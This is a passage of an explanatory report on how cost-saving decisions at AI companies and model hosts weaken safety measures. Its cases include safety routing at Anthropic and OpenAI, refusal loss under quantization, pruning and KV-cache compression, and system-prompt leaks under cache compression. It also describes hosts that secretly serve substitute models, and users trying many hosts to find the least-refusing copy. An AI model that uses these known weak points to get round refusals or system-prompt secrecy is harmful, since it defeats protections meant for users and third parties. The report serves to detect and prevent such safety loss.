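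Anthropic has also made some refusals more expensive for the customer. As of September 2026, it charges for blocked requests about biology, language-model development and reasoning extraction even if the model has not written anything. Cybersecurity requests blocked before the model writes anything are still free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies only where its classifiers make few mistakes. An attacker who tries thousands of versions of a request would now pay for each attempt, as would a customer whose harmless request is blocked by mistake.

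The price gap between the models has narrowed. Fable 5.1 kept the original base prices but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reading stored text. A Fable 5.2 reply in the 100,000-token conversation would therefore cost 20 cents, compared with about 16 cents for a discounted reply from Opus 4.8. A flagged biology request would cost about 18 cents, because the customer would also pay for Fable 5.2's blocked attempt. The customer's saving has therefore fallen from 50% to 19% for cybersecurity requests and 9% for biology requests.

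Anthropic uses fallback even where it appears to save nothing. It now sends some cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 costs $5 and $25 per million tokens, the same as Opus 4.8 did in June. It has also extended fallback to Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and some of these switches may save money.

### OpenAI sends sensitive conversations to reasoning models

OpenAI started by switching risky conversations to a more expensive model. ChatGPT's router already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the router would soon do the same with some conversations that showed signs of acute distress, sending them to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models applied safety guidelines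 more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

By the end of the month, OpenAI had started testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. He said the conversation might move to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such situations.

The use of reasoning models did not last long. On October 3, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the quick model, made with guidance from mental health experts. OpenAI said that Instant now performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations, so it would send them to Instant when a user had chosen the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. Both the release notes and OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) give faster help as the reason for the change.

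This change reduced costs, but the stated reason is also plausible, because someone in distress may stop waiting for a model that takes a minute to reply. If the quick model answered equally well, the switch improved the service as well as saving money.

### Why OpenAI withdrew automatic switching

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of ChatGPT Free and Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was meant "to maximize choice".

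News reports gave other reasons for the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a Wired report in which a source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and many people did not want to wait. OpenAI told Wired that Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

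Journalists also pointed to cost. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI was spending heavily. OpenAI does not appear to have given cost as a reason. Cost and speed are compatible explanations, since a reasoning model's extra tokens make it both expensive and slow.

The speed explanation has some independent support. OpenAI had already added a control for reasoning time in September 2025, after paying users complained about slow answers. In January 2026, it shortened the standard reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, again because users preferred faster responses. But shorter reasoning also saved money, so either motive could explain these changes.

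The possible savings were large. Shortly after the router's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that use of reasoning models had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. If a reply with reasoning costs ten times as much as an instant one, then by the formula used earlier for Gooen's risky tasks, raising the share of reasoning replies from 1% to 7% increases the average cost by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times that of an instant reply. Raising it from 7% to 24% nearly doubles the average cost, to 3.16 times.

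These numbers are only illustrative, because the share of users is not the same as the share of replies. If people who used reasoning did so for only one reply in five, the share of free users' replies that used it would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%, and the average cost would rise by about 11%. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate the actual change.

Sensitive conversations could account for only a small part of the increase, since the router also sent difficult questions to reasoning models. If one reply in 500 involved signs of distress, using a reasoning model for those replies would add only 1.8% to the cost of instant replies. OpenAI could have kept reasoning for distress while removing it for difficult questions, in line with Gooen's argument about limiting expensive protection to a few risky tasks. But for most users, it had already moved sensitive conversations to Instant.

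### Had the cheaper model become safer?

The Decoder and Gizmodo reported that the December change removed a safety feature, because the router had directed people in distress to models that could handle such conversations better. The release notes suggest that the loss was smaller. Since October, GPT-5 Instant would normally have answered a free user in distress on the automatic setting, and from December GPT-5.2 Instant did so by default. The larger change in how ChatGPT handled distress came in October, and these reports covered it less.

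OpenAI defended the December change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. Neither news report includes the scores or identifies the model OpenAI compared it with. An improvement over the previous Instant model would be encouraging, but a comparison with the reasoning model that originally handled these conversations is more useful. OpenAI made that comparison in October, saying that Instant performed "just as well", but the release note contains no figures or description of the tests.

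The claim is plausible because reasoning did not always make models safer in the experiments described earlier, and training a quick model for a specific situation could make up for its lack of reasoning. But benchmark scores alone would not show whether real users in distress were better or worse off. OpenAI could investigate by comparing what happened in similar conversations before and after each change, although it would have to protect users' privacy.

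### What replaced the routing in 2026

For free users, OpenAI has continued to rely on improving the default model. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone in May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, OpenAI said the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in subjects such as medicine and law. That is a safety improvement of a kind, but the figure doesn't measure how well the model responds to someone in crisis.

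In August, OpenAI began giving Free and Go users GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, along with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, pressing the button makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model. GPT-6 Luna began replacing GPT-5.6 Luna in October, according to the release notes. Free users can therefore still get reasoning, but only on request and from a cheap model.

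Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI made it an optional setting in March 2026 and ended it for Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14. In the announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", so it had evidently separated safety switching from the feature that detected difficult questions. OpenAI didn't specify there which model takes over, how often this happens or whether it also applies to free users, so it is unclear whether the remaining switching is expensive.

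OpenAI also added protections that do not depend on a stronger model. In January 2026, it introduced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter safeguards if so. In May, it began letting adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of a serious suicide risk. Human review of a conversation can cost far more than a reply from a reasoning model. OpenAI may be able to afford it because the automated systems select only a few conversations for review, much like the first stage of a cascade.

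### Cost, income and impatient users

The two cases fit the idea that a cheaper safeguard is more likely to last. Anthropic has kept sending risky requests to cheaper models through two updates to Fable, and has extended the practice to other Claude models. OpenAI sent them to more expensive models, but started replacing that system after a month and chose a cheaper model as the replacement.

However, user preferences explain both histories at least as well as lower computing costs do. Anthropic's customers disliked losing access to the stronger model, so it reduced the number of fallbacks, even though its most expensive model then had to handle more requests. ChatGPT's free users disliked waiting, so OpenAI gave them a faster model. Lower computing costs can explain OpenAI's decision, but not why Anthropic allowed Fable 5 to answer more biology questions.

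Revenue may explain more than computing costs alone. Developers pay Anthropic more for an answer from Fable than for one from Opus, so wrongly sending a harmless request to Opus can reduce Anthropic's revenue. A free ChatGPT user pays nothing whichever model replies. When OpenAI began testing advertisements for Free and Go users in February 2026, it excluded conversations about mental health, so it would not earn advertising revenue from most of the conversations that the original safety routing was meant to protect.

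The dangers also differ. Anthropic was trying to stop users from harming other people, and a less capable model can be safer for that because it can give less help. OpenAI was trying to protect the users themselves, which requires a model that responds well. A company concerned only with safety could therefore have chosen a weaker model for a suspected hacker and a stronger one for someone in distress. Two cases with different users, risks and business models are not enough to determine how much of the outcome was due to cost.

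OpenAI's free and paying users are a somewhat closer comparison, because they used the same product from the same company. Free and Go users lost automatic switching in December 2025, while Plus and Pro users kept some form of it for another nine months. This fits the idea that OpenAI was more willing to pay for reasoning when the user was also paying. But Plus subscribers already used reasoning models far more often than free users before the router existed, so they may also have been more willing to wait.

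## How does pressure to save weaken a safeguard already in use?

OpenAI announced its decision to stop switching free ChatGPT users to reasoning models, but other safeguards can weaken without an announcement, and sometimes without anyone intending it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this happens in industries such as shipping. Managers press their staff to cut costs, while staff look for ways to do the same work with less effort. Both push the work toward the limit of what is safe. Each step may be harmless by itself, so people can cross the limit without realizing how close they were.

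One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the business had allowed extra equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers and tight schedules. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could see the combined effect on the ship.

A weakened safeguard is harder to notice when there are several, because the others usually prevent an accident. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier independently stops 90% of the rest, so 1% get a harmful answer. If two teams cut costs, one on the model and one on the classifier, and both rates fall to 80%, then 4% get a harmful answer. That is four times as many, although each team weakened its own safeguard only slightly.

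Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps them going. He thought the most promising approach was to show decision-makers exactly where the limits were.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes how the company unknowingly made Claude Code worse through three changes.

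On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, so on April 7 it restored high effort.

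On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. By then the stored conversation has expired from the cache, and the model has to process it again at full price. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to leave less text to process, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices.

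The deletions also stopped later requests from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. So the change probably increased token use, though it was meant to reduce it. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find it and released a fix on April 10.

The new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which used more output tokens. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more. The instruction had caused no problems in several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

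Anthropic said it made the first two changes to reduce waiting and to make customers' usage limits last longer. It did not mention its own computing bill, although all three changes would have reduced it if they had worked as intended.

### Would anyone notice a weaker safeguard?

The Claude Code problems affected the quality of programming help, and Anthropic reported no loss of safety. But it investigated because customers complained, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Customers are much less likely to complain about a weaker safeguard. Someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it, and most other people never make a request that the safeguard should block. If they noticed any change, it would probably be fewer mistaken refusals, which they would welcome.

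The company therefore has to look for the loss itself, and small losses are hard to detect. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a cheaper setting lowers this to 87%. The model now answers 13% of them instead of 10%, an increase of almost a third. If the company tests each version on a different random set of *n* requests, the uncertainty in the measured difference is:

standard error = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / *n*)

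With 200 requests per version, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than the loss. The company would need about 1,800 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual significance level. Testing both versions on the same requests would reduce that number.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also said it would introduce changes more gradually if they could make the model less capable, and have more employees use the same version as customers. These steps would help protect a safeguard only if the tests include harmful requests.

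### Models stored at lower precision

A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing it to 4 bits produces a copy of about 3.5 gigabytes, which can run on cheaper hardware. People who make these copies usually check that the answers are still good, but that does not guarantee that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to seven billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows five of these cases. GPTQ and AWQ are common 4-bit quantization methods, and Q2_K is a format of roughly 2 to 3 bits.

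| Model | Method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ had this problem. None of the 16 copies in formats with 5 to 8 bits did, and their refusal rates changed by less than three points. The same was true of six copies in another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, though Kadadekar rejected one of them after further safety checks. So the number of bits alone does not determine how much protection a copy loses.

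Other tests found little or no loss of safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. It answered about 82% of harmless requests at all three precisions. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), an 8-bit format lowered the share of safe answers from 92.9% to 92.4% for Gemma-7B and from 83.3% to 82.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For Gemma-7B, even AWQ and GPTQ made no clear difference.

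A third method, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of Gemma-7B's answers invalid. The compressed model gave no harmful answers, so a company that counted only harmful answers would have judged it safe.

The results vary too much for a host to assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model refuse more. But according to a later paper on compressed memory, *Q-resafe* (Chen et al., 2025) found a consistent loss of safety across 66 compressed copies.

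Q-resafe repairs a model's safety after compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) objects that this repair requires more training data and gives up some of the efficiency compression was meant to provide. It proposes adding safe behavior to what the compression software is designed to preserve. Kadadekar's results suggest that using at least 5 bits and testing the refusals directly is a simpler precaution.

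Kadadekar also found that copies that refused less often began their refusals in more varied ways, which could serve as a warning sign. A score for such changes flagged all nine dangerous cases and a tenth borderline one. But Kadadekar designed the score using the same data, so it might miss cases in other models.

### Models with layers removed

Pruning makes a model cheaper to run by removing parts of it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterward.

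A host could hardly miss damage this severe, because the models also lost almost all their ability to do school mathematics or use software tools. But developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to restore its abilities, and if they retrain it only on ordinary tasks, it could seem repaired while still lacking much of its protection. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained the pruned Qwen model without safety examples, it still refused only half of the unsafe prompts.

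Pruning can also make a model safer if that is its purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing parts linked to unsafe behavior raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. Another method keeps the parts that matter most for safety. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned by 30% with this method accepted 21.6% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 35.3% for ordinary pruning. Both methods require the developer to consider safety when choosing what to remove.

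### Compressed memory of the conversation

A company can also leave the model unchanged and compress its key-value (KV) cache, the numbers it stores for every earlier token so that it does not have to reprocess the text as it writes. In long conversations, this cache can take up most of the memory, and compressing it lets the same hardware serve more users.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of refusals that disappeared:

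lost refusals = requests refused before compression but answered after it / requests refused before compression

The table shows the losses for six models before and after a repair, on a test with 520 harmful requests. The last column is the extra cache memory the repair needs.

| Model | Precision | Refusals lost | Lost after repair | Extra memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
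| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |

Mistral-7B's loss of refusals would be the easiest to overlook. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so a host that monitored only perplexity would have seen almost no change. Qwen-2.5-7B lost far more refusals, but its general ability also collapsed, so ordinary tests would have revealed a problem.

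Models often lost refusals suddenly as compression increased. Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1% of its refusals when compressed to 3 bits, but more than 90% at 2 bits. Larger models tolerated more compression, but even Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Milder compression sometimes weakened refusals too. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with two of its 8-bit cache formats. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one and 7.1% with the other. It had lost only 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit format that used evenly spaced values.

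Xu and colleagues explain the losses by the way compression rounds numbers. The cache contains many channels, each holding one number per token. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, the gap between the values that the software can store depends on the widest range in any channel:

gap = widest range / (2^bits − 1)

Suppose several channels share one scale, and the widest has a range of 60. At 4 bits, the gap between adjacent values is 60 / 15, or 4. A channel with a range of only 3 may round to a single value and lose all its information. If the model relies on that channel to recognize harmful requests, it may stop refusing them, yet perplexity hardly changes because it averages over everything the model does. With its own scale, that channel would have a gap of 3 / 15, or 0.2.

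For most models, the repair gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. This doesn't help much when the channels that matter for refusals have the widest ranges. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers instead kept the first two layers at full precision. Choosing the right repair took about 35 minutes on a graphics processor per model, and the repairs slowed the models by less than 1%. A host could therefore keep most of the savings, but only if it knew the model needed repair. For Mistral-7B, the repair restored only about half of the lost refusals.

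Some methods save memory by discarding parts of the KV cache. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five of these methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They compressed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The same prompt serves many requests, so it is an obvious place to save memory, but it may also contain safety rules.

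Each test prompt contained a rule not to reveal the instructions, followed by an ordinary instruction about how to answer. When the software compressed the cache by discarding more of it, the models generally kept following the ordinary instruction but began to reveal the prompt when asked. With very heavy compression they revealed less again, because they had lost the text they were meant to keep secret.

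The models broke the secrecy rule largely because most of the compression methods discarded more of it than of the other instruction. Reversing the order of the two instructions changed which one was weakened more. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by removing a similar share of each instruction, or by marking important words that the software had to keep. To use either fix, a developer who writes a safety rule into the system prompt would first need to know that the host compresses the prompt.

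### What third-party hosts run

Companies that host open-weight models choose their own ways to save money, and customers often cannot tell which ones each host uses. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that hosts usually do not document their settings or serving software.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared hosts by requesting random numbers and strings, because models produce recognizable patterns when asked for random output. They found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A safety test on one host may therefore not apply to another, though a difference in output does not show that either copy is less safe.

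Some sellers also supply a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

A host can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper copy. If 10% of requests go to a copy that has lost 15% of its refusals, the service as a whole loses only 1.5% of its refusals. Zhang and colleagues' method could usually detect a substitute that handled 30% of requests, if its answers differed enough from the original's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had concluded that no software test could reliably catch a host determined to cheat. It recommended that hosts publish the exact model version and precision they use, or run models on hardware that can prove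 what software it is running.

Even honest hosts create a problem for a developer who relies on refusals trained into a model, because someone with a harmful purpose can try several hosts and stay with the one whose copy refuses least.

### Bing's limit on long chats

Customers can also push a company to relax a safeguard that saves it money. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first with no limit on conversation length. In some long chats, the bot gave strange or rude answers. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being a question and a reply. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

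Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* explains that users asked for longer chats, and within days the company raised Bing Chat's limits to six turns per session and 60 chats per day. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* reported an increase to ten turns per session in March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported an increase to 30 in June.

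Each increase could raise Microsoft's costs considerably, because a chatbot normally rereads the earlier conversation on every turn. If every turn adds one unit of text, the model reads one unit on the first turn, two on the second and so on. The total input over *n* turns is:

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Input for a full session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
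| February, first limit | 5 | 50 | 15 units |
| February, days later | 6 | 60 | 21 units |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | 55 units |
| Between March and June | 15 | 150 | 120 units |
| Between March and June | 20 | 200 | 210 units |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | 465 units |

A 30-turn session has six times as many turns as a five-turn session but needs 31 times as much input. Splitting the same 30 questions into six sessions of five turns would use 90 units of input, or 81% less. At $5 per million tokens and 500 tokens per unit, input would cost $1.16 for the long session and about 23 cents in total for the six short ones.

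Caching would narrow the gap. At the Anthropic cache prices used earlier, the long session would cost about 20 cents and the six short ones about 11 cents. Microsoft's actual costs may also have grown more slowly than the formula implies, since *The new Bing* (2023), the company's guide to the product's safety measures, says the software sent the model only the "recent conversation history."

The same guide lists the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift," meaning replies that become repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone. It does not mention cost. The limit addressed a safety problem and also saved money, which is what supporters of alignment windfalls hope for. Microsoft still raised it sixfold within four months, perhaps because a new product needs users and longer chats were worth more to the company than a smaller computing bill.

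Microsoft had also improved Bing Chat, so relaxing the limit did not necessarily make it less safe. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. When Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns, its executive Yusuf Mehdi said steady progress with quality had given the company the confidence to do so. But the announcements of the increases included no test results, so they do not show whether a 30-turn chat in June was as safe as a five-turn chat in February.

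In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. It said it would make them more reliable in long conversations, rather than restrict users to a few turns. Cost pressure could add to the problem, because compressing the cache saves a company the most money in long conversations.

Anthropic introduced a much narrower limit that month, letting some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. It intended this for extreme cases and presented it mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. The limit saves almost no money, but few customers will ever encounter it, so Anthropic has little commercial reason to relax it.

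### Ubuntu's decision to drop a protection

Giving up a protection to improve performance can be reasonable if the people responsible know what they are giving up. In 2025, the developers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, decided to remove some protections against Spectre from the software that runs calculations on Intel graphics chips. Spectre attacks can expose private data by exploiting how a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need. Removing the protections could make these calculations up to 20% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*.

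Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) quotes the developers' explanation for disabling a second layer of protection against Spectre. Security teams at Intel and at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed that this layer no longer added enough security to justify the loss of speed. The kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre, and the graphics software would warn people who used a modified kernel without that protection. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs the site, agreed, because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have easier options.

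Club386 reported in *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* that Intel was already distributing its own packages without these protections, and it expected Ubuntu's change to arrive in version 25.10. Tom's Hardware described the remaining risk as unknown.

The decision came close to what Rasmussen recommended. The developers stated how much speed they would gain, which protection would remain and when that protection would not apply. But Ubuntu users now depend more on the kernel's protection. If the kernel's developers later weaken it to gain speed, the graphics software will no longer provide a backup.

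When an AI company saves money by quantizing a model or raising the score at which a classifier flags a request, it could likewise publish the share of harmful requests blocked before and after the change. It could also name the other safeguard it expects to catch the rest, so the team responsible for that safeguard knows not to weaken it.
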